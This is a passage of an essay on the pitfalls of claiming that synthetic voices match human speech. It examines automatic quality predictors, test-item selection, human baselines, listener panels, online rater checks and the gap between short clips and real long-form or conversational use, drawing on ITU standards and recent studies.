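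Predictors seem to have the same ceiling. Across the 11 systems that Shen, Wu and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.12 points for the predictor UTMOSv2 and 0.07 for DNSMOS. Some systems equalled or beat the real recordings. The predictors' rankings barely correlated with listeners' rankings for naturalness (0.12 and 0.09). Averaging the predicted scores over ten rounds of cloning raised the correlations to 0.46 and 0.25, but with only 11 systems, a correlation below about 0.6 could easily be chance. Lechler and Balić suggest training predictors on MUSHRA scores, which would give them finer distinctions to learn near the top.

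Predictors also miss faults that listeners find obvious. Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, tested this in Japanese, where the wrong pattern of high and low pitch can change a word's meaning. They reversed the pattern in some phrases of synthetic sentences. Fifteen native speakers rated the correct versions 4.00 on average, those with a few errors 3.19 and those with many errors 2.16. The average score from each of the six predictors changed by no more than about 0.1 points. The predictors mostly ranked noise, clipping and compression in the same order as the listeners. None had trained on Japanese speech, which may explain part of the failure, but developers routinely use these predictors across languages.

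A predicted score may also depend more on who is speaking than on how well the system works. In Takagi and colleagues' test, five of the six predictors gave lower-pitched speakers higher scores, but listeners showed no such preference. *Prominence and Boundary Strength Modulation in Speech Synthesis* (2026) used the predictor UTMOSv2 to compare several versions of a speech system. Natural speech averaged 3.02, close to the synthetic versions' 2.85 to 2.95, but the choice of speaker explained 90.3% of the variation in the scores and the choice of system only 1.3%. These scores were in the middle of the scale, so their closeness was not a ceiling effect.

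Minixhofer and colleagues built a measure that is not trained on listeners' ratings. It compares the distributions of features such as pitch, speaking rate and speaker identity in synthetic speech with those in real speech and in noise. The score for each feature is 100 × N / (R + N), where R is the distance from real speech and N is the distance from the nearest kind of noise. Of the 16 measures they compared, only this one had a correlation above 0.5 with listeners' judgements in every test, averaging 0.67. But its scores are also close together near the top. The four systems with the highest naturalness ratings scored between 90.2 and 91.8, and the real recordings scored 93.2.

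## Which items were played, and against which human recordings?

A synthetic voice can tie with a human one because the test sentences were easy or because the human recording was poor. Developers usually choose both the sentences and the recordings, and a larger panel or a finer rating scale cannot correct a bad choice.

### The search for critical material

ITU's BS.1116 tests allow only critical material, the items that put a system under the most strain. Codecs fail in different ways. For example, one may blur the start of a drumbeat, while another roughens a sustained note. A group of skilled listeners who know what faults to expect therefore has to search for new items for each system in each test. They start from a very broad range of recordings, can add new ones made for the purpose, and agree on how loud each excerpt should be. ITU warns that the search usually takes a long time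 and that a test without critical items for each system will be inconclusive.

Anything that a broadcaster might transmit is eligible, but artificial signals designed to break a particular system are not. The group choosing the excerpts should consider how often each kind of material occurs in real broadcasts, and avoid pieces so attractive or so tiresome that listeners stop concentrating on faults. As a rough guide, a test needs one and a half times as many excerpts as systems, and at least five. That is few by the standards of speech research, but experts who hear no fault in the hardest excerpts that other experts could find are unlikely to hear one in easier material.

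### Random sentences and rare faults

Speech researchers usually play short, isolated sentences, which avoids tiring the listeners. According to King, they very often choose the sentences at random. This stops developers from picking the ones their system reads best, but a small random sample will often miss a rare fault.

If a system garbles one sentence in 50, a test of 30 random sentences has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of containing no garbled ones. The developer would need about 150 sentences for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Even then, the average score can hide the fault. If garbled sentences score 1 and the rest score 4.5, the fault lowers the system's long-run average by only 0.07, about as much as scores moved when Google repeated its own tests. But a phone line that used the system to speak 10,000 sentences a day would garble about 200 of them.

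Developers can also remove faulty clips before the test. The newest systems produce a different reading each time, and occasionally a bad one, so the standard remedy is to run the clips through a speech recogniser and discard those that do not match the text. King notes that developers rarely report doing this. The filter is fair only if the finished product uses it too, because otherwise listeners are judging a better system than customers will get.

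*Effect of data reduction on sequence-to-sequence neural TTS* (2018) describes listening tests that used only sentences on which none of the systems became unstable. This suited the researchers' aim of comparing sound quality and likeness to the speaker. But a claim of parity with human speech based on these tests would ignore the sentences on which a human reader has the clearest advantage.

Another problem is that test sentences may appear in a system's training data. King points out that Spark-TTS, a 2025 system, was trained on almost all the public speech data in English and Mandarin. That included VCTK, which researchers commonly use to test voice cloning, so a test on VCTK cannot show how well Spark-TTS handles new speakers and sentences.

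### What makes a sentence hard?

In their advice to reviewers, Cooper and colleagues suggest using difficult text to expose differences, and give the 100 sentences in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Text-to-Speech* (2019) as an example. Some are realistic, such as "X Y Z", which resembles a spelled-out booking code. Others are odd word combinations, such as "allergic trouser" and "A backbone contests the chaos". King criticises a later set of "hard sentences" because they are unlikely to occur in real use.

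Odd sentences are also a poor basis for comparison with people. It is unclear which word to stress in "A backbone contests the chaos", so a human reader may sound unnatural too. King prefers a set by Łajszczak and colleagues (2024), which groups realistic sentences by type of difficulty, such as foreign words, questions and compound nouns. A failure on one group then suggests which part of the system to fix. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to 1,645 test cases, including web addresses and formulas, but uses an AI model as the main judge.

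*Audio Turing Test* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used clips of difficult Chinese texts, which contained numbers and symbols, English words, emotional speech, classical literature, or characters with more than one pronunciation. The 857 listeners labelled each clip human (scored 1), unclear (0.5) or machine (0). The best of five systems, Seed-TTS, averaged 0.417, and GPT-4o averaged 0.138. Wang and colleagues contrast these results with the near-human mean opinion scores in earlier papers.

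The contrast is less clear than it looks, because the study included no plain sentences for comparison and did not score people reading the same texts. Each system scored about the same on every kind of text, and listeners mostly complained of abrupt intonation and flat or misplaced emotion, so the systems may have done nearly as badly on easy text. Human recordings appeared only as attention checks, and the researchers discarded any batch of answers in which a listener recognised neither of the two recordings as human. Even a perfect imitation might score well below 1, since listeners in the fooling-rate study by Varadhan and colleagues judged real recordings to be human only 71% to 78% of the time.

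Newer systems have scored higher on the same benchmark. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 0.483, or 0.515 with instructions on delivery. These scores came from Auto-ATT, an AI judge that Wang and colleagues trained on listeners' answers. In their comparison, its ranking of voices differed from their listeners' ranking on the order of about a third of the pairs. As with a fooling rate, a score near 0.5 would mean parity only if people reading the same texts also scored about 0.5.

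*NVV-SuperBench* (Xue, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested sounds that are not words, such as laughs, sighs and sobs. Raters heard 450 clips per language, ten for each of 45 kinds of sound. For English, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.07 for overall naturalness but 2.68 for how convincing these sounds were, where 0 meant the sound was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.00 for naturalness, although a speech recogniser found about 59 errors per 100 words in its clips. Flash sometimes repeated text, read out its own instructions or laughed for too long. A listener who does not check the words against the text can rate such a clip as natural.

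Hard items can favour one system over another. In *JaiTTS* (2026), the developers of a Thai voice system compared it with two commercial rivals on 30 texts, 23 of which contained numbers, foreign words or both. Their system won 283 of 400 comparisons and lost 58. Evaluators were told to put accurate reading first, so the total reflects how well the systems handled numbers and foreign words more than how well they read ordinary Thai sentences. This is one reason the ITU wants tests to include critical items for every system.

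Unlike the Swedish study described earlier, none of these tests measured people on the same difficult items as the machines. In that study, rare words separated the machines from one another but did not widen the gap between the best machine and the human.

### What a fair human baseline needs

King thinks that when synthetic speech scores higher than real speech, the most likely cause is careless experimental design. Researchers may have used noisy recordings or, as with LJSpeech, sentences cut from a longer reading, while the synthetic voice produces each sentence as a complete utterance with a clean signal. If these flaws lower the human score by 0.3 points, a system that is 0.3 points worse than a good recording will appear to match people. Adding listeners would make the scores more precise but would not correct this error.

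The choice of reference recordings can affect the result even when the recordings are sound. Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Is Natural Always Appropriate?*, asked 150 native English speakers to rate how human-like 30 sentences sounded when spoken by five systems and in reference recordings. Speakers in podcasts and television dialogue scored higher than an audiobook narrator and anime voice actors. The researchers suspect that listeners marked the narrator down for an Irish accent or an older-sounding voice. The same system could therefore match the audiobook narrator and fall short of the podcast speakers. For the sentences suited to an AI assistant, the reference was a synthetic ElevenLabs voice, so matching it would not show that a system had matched a human speaker.

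A fair baseline needs a human speaker recorded for the task, saying the same words in the same situation, with sound quality that matches the machine's clips. Cooper and colleagues say the clips should also be equally loud, because volume affects ratings of naturalness. They also warn that if the speakers differ, listeners may simply prefer one person's voice.

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) met most of these conditions. Trained actors had improvised calls between customers and service staff. The researchers randomly sampled 120 of the staff's turns, in proportion to the mix of business types in the collection, and had six commercial systems speak the same words. Listeners heard the customer's previous turn, then the actor's version and a system's version in either order.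 All the clips went through a simulated phone line at the same level.

In the customer-service study, listeners chose the system as sounding more like a real person in only 19% of trials on average, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2, and no system came close to 50%. In the fooling-rate study, the two commercial voices had a d′ of about zero against actors. ElevenLabs took part in both studies, with a newer model in the customer-service study, so the comparison more likely became harder than the technology got worse. Listeners in the customer-service study heard the human and the machine say the same line, and heard what the line was answering.

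The actors also had an advantage, since the words were their own and they knew the whole conversation. The systems received only a transcript, with no context or instructions on delivery. This is realistic, because many voice agents pass text to the speech system in much the same way. But it means the 19% reflects both how human the voices sound and how much the actors gained from understanding the call. Recording a second actor who read the transcript without context would separate the two.

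The phone line may also have affected the comparison between synthetic and natural speech. King reports that when the organisers of the 2009 Blizzard Challenge simulated a phone line, synthetic speech lost more intelligibility than natural speech did. Systems were very different in 2009, but a developer who plans to use a voice on calls should test it over a phone line instead of assuming that the line will hide its faults.

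### Sentences and voices as samples

Ratings by one listener tend to be similar, and ratings of one sentence do too. If a system misreads a name, every listener hears the same mistake, and asking more of them adds little information about how it reads other names. When the machine's true gap from the human varies between sentences with a standard deviation s, and individual comparisons have a random error e, the standard error of the average gap is

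√(s²/n + e²/(nk))

n is the number of sentences and k is the number of ratings per sentence. Increasing k reduces only the second term. Suppose s is 0.6 points, e is 1.5 points, and the developer can afford 1,200 ratings. The standard error is about 0.12 with 30 sentences rated 40 times each, and about 0.07 with 120 sentences rated ten times each. Treating all 1,200 ratings as independent would give about 0.05 in both cases. With that standard error, an observed gap of up to 0.17 would pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.25. With the correct standard error for 30 sentences, the largest gap that would pass is about 0.06.

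Amazon's *Comprehensive evaluation of statistical speech waveform synthesis* (2018) collected ten ratings for each of 200 sentences from areas in which the company needed synthetic speech, such as news, navigation and spelling. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) reports that in tests with fewer than about 40 listeners and 40 sentences, adding listeners did more than adding sentences to bring the ranking of systems closer to that of the full test. But the smaller sets of sentences came from the full test, so the experiment could not show how much the ranking would change with entirely new ones.

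Wang and colleagues treated listeners, but not texts, as a sample, so their narrow range for Seed-TTS (0.398 to 0.438) indicates how other listeners might judge the same material. It does not cover new texts or voices. Scores for individual Seed-TTS voices ran from 0.35 to 0.47, a wider gap than the 0.03 between Seed-TTS and the next system.

Girard and colleagues used eight voices for each system and allowed for variation between turns, voices and individual clips. Human-likeness varied about 0.8 times as much between voices within a system as between systems. A developer who tests only one voice can therefore claim parity for that voice, but has little evidence about the system's other voices.

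### Do hard items exaggerate the faults?

Developers can reasonably object that a test full of formulas and sobbing is a poor guide to how well a voice will read the weather forecast. *NVV-SuperBench* gives burps the same weight as breaths, although people breathe far more often. The ITU's instruction to consider how often material occurs in real broadcasts is meant to prevent this kind of distortion. But it is in tension with the demand for items that strain the system, and the standard gives no formula for balancing the two.

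Reporting typical and hard items separately avoids having to choose how to weight them in a single average. Suppose a synthetic voice scores 0.02 points below a person on ordinary sentences and 1.5 points below on sentences with numbers and drug names. In an audiobook where 5% of sentences are hard, the average gap is about 0.09. On a pharmacy phone line where 60% of sentences contain a dose or a drug name, it is about 0.9. A test with half of each would give an average gap of 0.76, which is wrong for both uses. With separate results, an audiobook publisher and a pharmacy can each apply their own proportions.

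*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) collected ratings from at least three people for each of about 130,000 clips. It reports acting, expressiveness, consistency of voice and sound quality separately, with no combined score. Some systems are in the top five for only one of these abilities.

Reporting the two sets of items separately costs more because each needs its own human baseline and enough sentences for its own equivalence test. The statistical threshold need not be stricter if the developer promises to claim parity only if the voice passes on both sets, as in the advertising rules described earlier.

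## Who was listening, and would other listeners have heard a difference?

Even with difficult sentences and a good human recording, a listening test won't reveal a machine's faults if the listeners don't notice them. Two panels can rate the same clips and disagree about whether the machine matches the person.

### Why broadcasters want experts

The ITU asks for experienced listeners in both of its broadcast standards, BS.1116 for very small faults and MUSHRA for larger ones, and warns that such listeners matter more as the systems get better. As faults become harder to hear, fewer listeners' grades contain information about them, and the other grades mostly add noise.

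Suppose two of 20 listeners hear a fault and mark the machine down by one point, while the other 18 don't hear it. The average difference is 0.1 points. If each listener's result also varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.13, so the test will probably miss the fault. Ten listeners who could all hear it would give an average difference of 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.16.

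In BS.1116 training, listeners work in groups of about three and discuss the faults they find. ITU reports that this can turn some people with little initial ability into experts for the purposes of the test. A listener who is expert enough to test older codecs may not be expert enough to test newer ones, whose remaining faults are harder to hear.

The MUSHRA standard defines listeners' experience by their performance. The ITU asks each listener to rate at least some clips twice, and measures both discrimination, which is how well the listener perceives differences between clips, and reliability, which is how close the repeated ratings of the same clip are. A listener who rates every clip 80 is perfectly reliable but does not discriminate at all. Only listeners who qualify as experienced should count in the final analysis.

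MUSHRA also has an exclusion rule that needs no repeated ratings. The researcher removes anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, or who scores the 7-kilohertz anchor above 90 on more than 15% of the items. In a test with ten items, a listener can make each mistake once but not twice. If more than a quarter of the panel scores the anchor above 90 on some item, the filter probably did little damage to that item, and the researcher does not exclude anyone for scoring that anchor highly.

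This rule casts some doubt on the MUSHRA test by Varadhan and colleagues, in which the human recordings averaged 74.8. If every listener had met the rule, the average would have been at least 76.5, even if all the permitted low scores had been zero. At least some listeners must therefore have broken the rule, and without their ratings the three synthetic voices that outscored the actors might not have done so.

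### Removing people who disagree

ITU's BS.1116 also forbids researchers from removing listeners because their scores are far from the average. It gives the example of a listener who identifies the processed version in every trial and always gives it 1.0, the worst possible grade. Even these grades must stay, because deleting them would make the data fit the researcher's expectations. A researcher who distrusts the results must run the whole experiment again with new listeners.

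The ban on deleting outliers matters a great deal for parity claims. If 17 people hear no difference between a synthetic voice and a human one, and three hear a faint metallic edge, the three are the outliers, and deleting their scores produces a perfect tie. Under the MUSHRA standard, researchers must investigate unusual individual scores, for instance by asking the listener whether the score was intended, and may delete a score only if it turns out to be a mistake.

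BS.1116 allows the researcher to remove people who fail a statistical test for guessing. This can produce a false difference, because about one guesser in 20 passes by luck at the usual 5% threshold. If 40 people hear two voices that sound the same, about two will pass, and their grades will show a difference. The researcher can avoid this by judging skill only on planted faults.

ITU also requires the test report to describe any rule for removing listeners, so that readers can judge it. Speech researchers often omit this description. Of the 80 conference papers that Chiang and colleagues checked, 68 did not explain how the researchers chose qualified raters or handled invalid answers.

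### Checking listeners over the internet

Most developers now recruit raters online. ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach*, known as P.808, describes how to run tests in which people listen at home on their own devices. ITU presents it as a complement to laboratory tests.

*An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) describes free software that runs the P.808 procedure on Mechanical Turk. It first tests the rater's hearing and checks that both earphones work. To check that the room is quiet enough, it then has the rater pick the better clip in each of four pairs, and it repeats this check if more than 30 minutes have passed. The clips to be rated include one whose quality the experimenter already knows and one in which a voice tells the rater which answer to select. The software discards the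 ratings of anyone who fails these checks or gives nearly every clip the same score.

To validate the software, Naderi and Cutler used recordings with 50 kinds of telephone damage that a laboratory panel had already rated. With the same number of ratings per condition, the online and laboratory scores had a correlation of 0.954 and typically differed by 0.24 points. This is good agreement for sorting telephone connections, but weaker evidence for parity tests, because a high correlation is easier to achieve when quality varies widely. Chen and colleagues claimed parity for VALL-E 2 based on a lead of 0.033 in paired comparisons, so a typical gap of 0.24 points between panels matters.

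Naderi and Cutler also ran one test on five days with different raters each time. Two noise-removal models scored within 0.03 points of each other in every run. Each led twice, and they tied once. The checks seemed to help. Agreement between the five runs was 0.72 for raters who passed every check and 0.29 for those who failed at least one, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers caution that the two groups differed in size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the checks. Raters with a detectable headset did no better than the others, but the software could detect a headset in only about 40% of sessions.

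These checks show that a rater can hear, has a suitable room and is paying attention, but not that the rater can hear what is wrong with a good synthetic voice.

### One voice and eight panels

Chiang and colleagues had several panels rate the same 200 clips, using the same question and scale. This was separate from their experiment with different instructions, described earlier. The table shows the scores for the synthetic voice VITS and the human narrator.

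| Panel | VITS | Human | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, anyone | 3.78 | 3.86 | 0.08 |
| Mechanical Turk, good work record | 3.74 | 3.74 | 0.00 |
| Good work record, living in the US | 3.79 | 3.87 | 0.08 |
| Good work record, living in India | 4.10 | 4.15 | 0.05 |
| Good work record, living in the UK | 3.17 | 3.71 | 0.54 |
| Good work record, passed a listening test | 3.96 | 4.16 | 0.20 |
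| Students at a Taiwanese university | 3.46 | 3.76 | 0.30 |
| Prolific, living in the US | 3.12 | 4.12 | 1.00 |

A good work record meant at least 1,000 completed tasks, with clients approving at least 95% of them. Researchers often rely on this filter, and here it produced an exact tie, so a developer who used it could have reported that VITS matched human recordings.

The tie depended partly on who was listening. Chiang and colleagues gave 90 workers with good records ten comparisons, each pairing a recording of the narrator with a synthetic version, and asked which was more natural. Only 29 of the 90 chose the narrator at least eight times out of ten. If all 90 had been guessing, about five would have reached that score, so most of the 29 could probably hear a difference. When only these 29 rated the clips, the narrator led VITS by 0.20 points, and two other synthetic voices swapped places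 in the ranking.

However, the test was a biased measure of hearing. Someone who heard every difference but preferred the smoother machine voice would have failed, so the test selected people who already preferred the narrator. A fairer test would ask which clip was the recording, or accept anyone who consistently chose either the narrator or the machine.

The largest contrast in the table is between two panels of people in the United States. On Mechanical Turk, 90 people put the narrator 0.08 points ahead, while on Prolific, nine people put her a full point ahead. Nine is a small panel, but the four groups of nine in the experiment on instructions also came from Prolific, and they put her 0.59 to 0.94 points ahead. Her large lead on Prolific therefore probably didn't depend on which nine people took part. Each of the nine rated all 200 clips, while a Mechanical Turk worker could rate as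 few as 20, so the Prolific panel had more chance to notice how the human recordings differed. Prolific also verified people's identity, which may have discouraged careless work.

Taiwanese students, whose first language was Chinese, separated the narrator from VITS more clearly than American workers on Mechanical Turk did. Careless listening by the American workers may explain this odd result, because it pulls scores together.

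### Evidence that skill matters

Audio engineers have argued for decades about whether anyone can hear the difference between CD-quality sound and "high-resolution" formats, which store more detail. *A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) combined 18 experiments with more than 400 participants. Participants answered correctly in 6,736 of 12,645 trials, or 53.3%. That is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but with that many trials the difference was very unlikely to be chance.

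Training made a much larger difference. In some experiments, participants first learned what to listen for, heard examples, or took a practice test and saw their results. Intagliata reports in *Human Ears Can Hear Better-Than-CD Quality (Just Barely)* that these listeners were right about 60% of the time. The results of these experiments were also more consistent than those of experiments without training.

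Reiss did not assign people to training at random, so other features of the experiments may have contributed. Many of the experiments with training also used longer excerpts or longer pauses, which went with better results. Even so, a null result from untrained listeners does not settle the question. In a 2007 experiment, people were right in 276 of 554 trials, which is almost exactly chance. Most of them had no training, and Reiss points out that some of the discs may not have contained any high-resolution sound. The total also combined two groups with very different scores. Audiophiles and audio professionals were right 53% of the time, and everyone else was right 34% of the time, a score too low to be plausibly explained by guessing.

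People can also acquire the skill without a teacher. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether news and magazine articles came from a person or an AI model. They paired each human article with an AI article of similar length on the same subject. The table shows the results for 60 articles, half of them by OpenAI's GPT-4o, with d′ calculated from the group averages.

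| Readers | AI articles taken for human | Human articles taken for human | d′ | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used AI for writing | 43% | 48% | 0.13 | 4.03 |
| Five who often did | 7% | 96% | 3.2 | 4.39 |

The first group could barely tell GPT-4o's articles from human ones, but the second group read the same articles and was rarely fooled. The first group was nearly as sure of its answers as the second, so confidence was a poor guide to skill. Readers in the first group treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while those in the second knew the particular words and sentence patterns that AI models overused.

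Across five sets totaling 300 articles, the majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong only once. Some of the AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro, and in some sets the researchers had tried to disguise the AI's style. Individual readers were less reliable. One caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, then 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the disguised o1-pro articles. That reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

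Nine readers are too few to establish how common this skill is. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with similar experience, so the results for these five are closer to an upper limit than to what typical chatbot users would achieve. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may not produce the patterns that readers recognized. But the study shows that how often AI text fools people can depend almost entirely on who is reading.

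The 2019 Blizzard Challenge complicates the case for using expert listeners. Language Log's *Blizzard Challenge* reproduces the organisers' appeal for volunteers to rate Chinese speech. Volunteers could join as "speech experts" or "everyone else", and paid listeners took the test in Edinburgh. Only the speech experts rated one of the systems to be as natural as the recordings.

This seems to be the opposite of what the ITU would predict, but volunteers decided for themselves whether they were experts. Someone who builds speech systems may notice buzzing or clicks and overlook a slightly odd rhythm that bothers other native speakers. Panel size may matter too. If there were fewer experts than other listeners and "as natural" meant no significant difference, the experts' ratings could have shown a tie between the system and the recordings only because their average was less precise. Expertise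 therefore needs its own test, such as whether the person can find planted faults.

### Raters who use AI

Online checks are meant to catch inattentive people, but a rater may now hand the job to an AI model. A program that understands speech could follow a spoken instruction to select "poor", and a chatbot can judge a written text in seconds. Russell and colleagues required a paragraph of explanation for each article, partly to ensure that people had read it, but this is weaker evidence than it used to be because a chatbot can write the explanation too.

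The effect on a parity test is hard to predict. AI raters that answer at random would pull the scores together, as careless people do. If many raters used the same model, their answers would agree closely, and a researcher who judged the panel by its consistency would think it excellent even if the shared judgement were wrong. Such a panel could report a tie where people would not, just as automatic predictors missed obvious pitch errors in Japanese.

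Identity checks show that a person owns the account, but not that the person did the listening. Testing some of the listeners in a supervised room would show whether the online panel's answers resemble those of people known to be listening.

### Experts or customers?

Developers can reasonably object that their customers are not experts. If only a trained engineer can hear the fault in a synthetic voice, it does not affect a caller asking when a shop opens. The ITU partly agrees. It does not primarily intend the results of its strictest test to apply to the general public, and it warns that screening listeners makes a test more efficient but can make the result less relevant.

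ITU still uses expert listeners because consumers use a broadcasting system for years, in many conditions, and a demanding test is meant to reveal in advance the problems they would eventually notice. Its MUSHRA standard adds that most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to faults after hearing them often. The experienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues fit this pattern, since they received no training or feedback from the researchers and had apparently learned from their own work with chatbots.

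It is less clear how well the argument applies to AI voices. In the 2026 brain-response study described earlier, brief training did not improve listeners' answers. Developers also replace their models often, so listeners may learn to recognise a fault just before it disappears. But some of the skill carries over between systems. Of the four experienced readers who had never used Claude, three caught at least 96.7% of its articles, while the fourth, who relied most on a list of typical AI words, caught 80%.

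The right panel depends on the claim. The claim that most callers won't notice should be tested on a sample of callers, since experts would make the test too strict. The claim that nobody can tell needs the best listeners available, because one person who can reliably tell disproves it. Varadhan and colleagues recruited ordinary native speakers, so the tie they found between two commercial voices and professional actors supports the first claim much better than the second.

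Even the first kind of claim may stop being true as listeners get used to a voice. Staff who hear a pharmacy's synthetic phone voice all day will probably learn to recognise it, though someone who phones twice a year may never do so.

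## Does parity in the test carry over to real use?

In a typical listening test, people wear headphones and judge a series of unrelated clips, each about ten seconds long. In real use, they may listen to a synthetic voice for an hour, hear it answer a question, talk back to it, strain to follow it in traffic, or hear it every day. They also usually want something from it, such as a story or dosage instructions. Each of these differences can widen or narrow the gap between the machine and the human baseline, so parity on short clips may not carry over to real use.

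### What came before the sentence

"She left on Tuesday" sounds natural with the stress on "she" or on "Tuesday", but only stress on "Tuesday" fits as an answer to "When did she leave?" Someone who hears the sentence alone can imagine a situation that suits whichever version the machine produced.

Sesame, a company that develops AI voice companions, tested how much this matters. *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025) describes two tests that paired clips from the company's speech model with actors' recordings from Expresso, the collection of conversational speech that Varadhan and colleagues also used. Eighty paid listeners judged about 15 pairs each on a seven-point scale. When they heard the clips without context and chose the one that felt more like human speech, they showed no clear preference. When they also received the previous 90 seconds of the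 conversation, as audio and text, and chose the more appropriate continuation, they consistently favoured the actors.

The tie was probably not just the result of a small panel. Eighty people judging 15 pairs each gives about 1,200 judgements. If those judgements were split evenly between the tests, the margin of error around a 50% win rate was about four points, or somewhat more because each person judged several pairs.

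The cause of the change is harder to identify because Sesame altered both the question and the context. Listeners might have favoured the actors on "appropriateness" even without the 90 seconds of context. Asking both questions with and without the context would have separated the two effects.

The sound of the preceding turn can also affect scores. Clark, Silen and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, tested this at Google with conversations read by two speakers. Online raters gave human turns 4.6 to 4.7 out of 5, with or without the previous turn. They gave synthetic turns 3.8 to 4.0 when they heard them alone, and 4.3 to 4.4 when another synthetic voice spoke first. The gap between human and machine shrank from about 0.75 points to about 0.3, although the synthetic clips were the same. When a person spoke first, the synthetic turns scored lower than they did after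 a synthetic voice, but no lower than when heard alone.

The effect was stronger in news articles, where one voice reads everything. Synthetic sentences scored lowest when they followed a human recording of the previous sentence. Raters judged naturalness when they heard a sentence alone and appropriateness when they heard it in context, and this change of question may explain part of the rise in scores after a synthetic voice. It can't explain the difference between synthetic and human context, because raters answered the same question in both. Clark and colleagues think raters were partly judging whether the clip's quality matched what came before it.

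In Sesame's test, the 90 seconds of context presumably came from the actors' recordings, so some listeners may have chosen the actor's continuation because it had the same voice quality and room sound, rather than because its delivery fitted the conversation better. Raters can be told to attend to delivery. *PromptTTSD* (2026), for example, asked them whether a clip's emotion, rhythm, energy and speed suited the dialogue. Such instructions should reduce the influence of matching sound, but probably won't remove it.

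### Minutes instead of seconds

Clark and colleagues also compared single sentences with whole paragraphs, using 103 paragraphs of news. Raters scored human paragraphs slightly higher than separate human sentences, but synthetic paragraphs lower than separate synthetic sentences, so the gap between human and synthetic speech was wider for paragraphs. The Google voice produced each sentence without information about the previous one, so it could not, for instance, put less stress on a name it had just mentioned.

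The researchers' data give little support to their suggestion that a paragraph's score may depend on its worst moment, with longer passages having more chances to contain a bad one. A paragraph's length had almost no correlation with its score, and the score of its best sentence predicted the paragraph's score slightly better (0.35) than the score of its worst sentence did (0.23).

The average score of a paragraph's sentences correlated at only 0.30 with the score of the whole paragraph. Part of this weakness must come from chance, because each clip had only eight ratings and the synthetic clips, all from one voice, probably varied little in quality. The result shows that sentence scores are a poor guide to which paragraphs will sound good, but they may still rank different systems correctly.

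Newer systems can produce many minutes of speech in one pass. *EMILIA2* (2026) introduces a large collection of speech for training such systems, two models trained on it, and a set of 118 human recordings that average 12 minutes. In one listening test, ten raters each judged five Chinese and five English recordings, picked at random from the set. For each recording, they heard the original and two versions from each model, one generated in one pass and one joined together from short pieces. The table shows their average naturalness ratings across both languages and the share of English words that a speech recogniser got wrong. The error rates for short sentences come from a different test set.

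| | Errors, short sentences | Errors, long recordings | Naturalness, long recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 2.1% | 3.0% | 4.55 |
| Emilia2-NAR, one pass | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.08 |
| Emilia2-NAR, joined pieces | – | 1.5% | 3.95 |
| Emilia2-AR, one pass | 1.9% | 6.8% | 4.08 |
| Emilia2-AR, joined pieces | – | 2.4% | 3.69 |

On short sentences, the speech recogniser made fewer errors on speech from both models than on human recordings. On long recordings, it made more than twice as many errors on the models' speech as on human speech. Joining short pieces brought the errors back below the human level but did not improve naturalness, which fell from 4.05 to 3.30 for Emilia2-AR in Chinese. The other three drops in naturalness were small enough to be due to chance.

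The half-point gap between the human recordings and the best synthetic versions can't be attributed entirely to length, because the raters did not score short clips from the same models. But the joined versions show how a short test can mislead. The pieces lasted about 25 seconds, longer than most test clips, yet a developer who tested them one at a time would have missed the changes in voice and rhythm at the joins. *Balalaika-Longform* (2026), a paper presenting a collection of long Russian recordings, likewise argues that output from systems that split their text can't show whether a model can sustain a reading.

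"Long-form" also means different things in different papers. The long passages in *Long-Context Speech Synthesis with Context-Aware Memory* (2025) lasted about a minute, whereas an audiobook lasts for hours. The researchers made ten of these passages by joining sentences, and ten listeners rated them.

Longer listening does not always favour human voices. *Choice of Voices*, published by Mozilla in 2020, had online listeners judge voices over several minutes of listening and also tested comprehension. Some machine voices scored higher than human ones. As with short clips, the result depends on which human readers were used.

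Still, more time helps a listener tell a machine from a person. If each stretch of speech gave independent and equally useful evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of stretches. Suppose d′ is 0.2 for ten-second clips, so listeners who hear one human and one machine clip correctly pick the machine 56% of the time. Six minutes contain 36 ten-second stretches, which would raise d′ to 1.2 and the success rate to 80%. Real listeners forget, and hearing the same flaw again adds less than hearing a new one, so d′ would grow more slowly. Even so, an equivalence margin that looks strict for a ten-second clip may be loose for an audiobook.

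### Talking back

Telephone engineers use conversation tests as well as listening tests. In the ITU's P.800 standard version, two people in separate rooms talk over the connection, then each rates it from excellent to bad and reports any difficulty in talking or hearing. Some faults matter only in conversation. A one-second delay does not change the sound of a recorded sentence, but it makes two people on a call keep interrupting each other.

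Voice assistants can have the same fault. Iribe and Kumar acknowledge that their model produces the speech in a conversation but does not control the conversation's structure, including turn-taking, pauses and pacing. A model could therefore match actors on isolated clips and still be recognizable as a machine on a call because it answers too late or talks over the caller.

*The Blizzard Challenge 2009* (King and Karaiskos, 2009) describes a simple substitute for a conversation test. Listeners read a question addressed to a restaurant enquiry service, heard a synthetic voice answer it, and rated how appropriate the answer sounded. Only two of the 19 teams built a voice for this task. One voice scored higher, but it also sounded more natural in general, so the organisers could not tell whether it had adapted better to the question.

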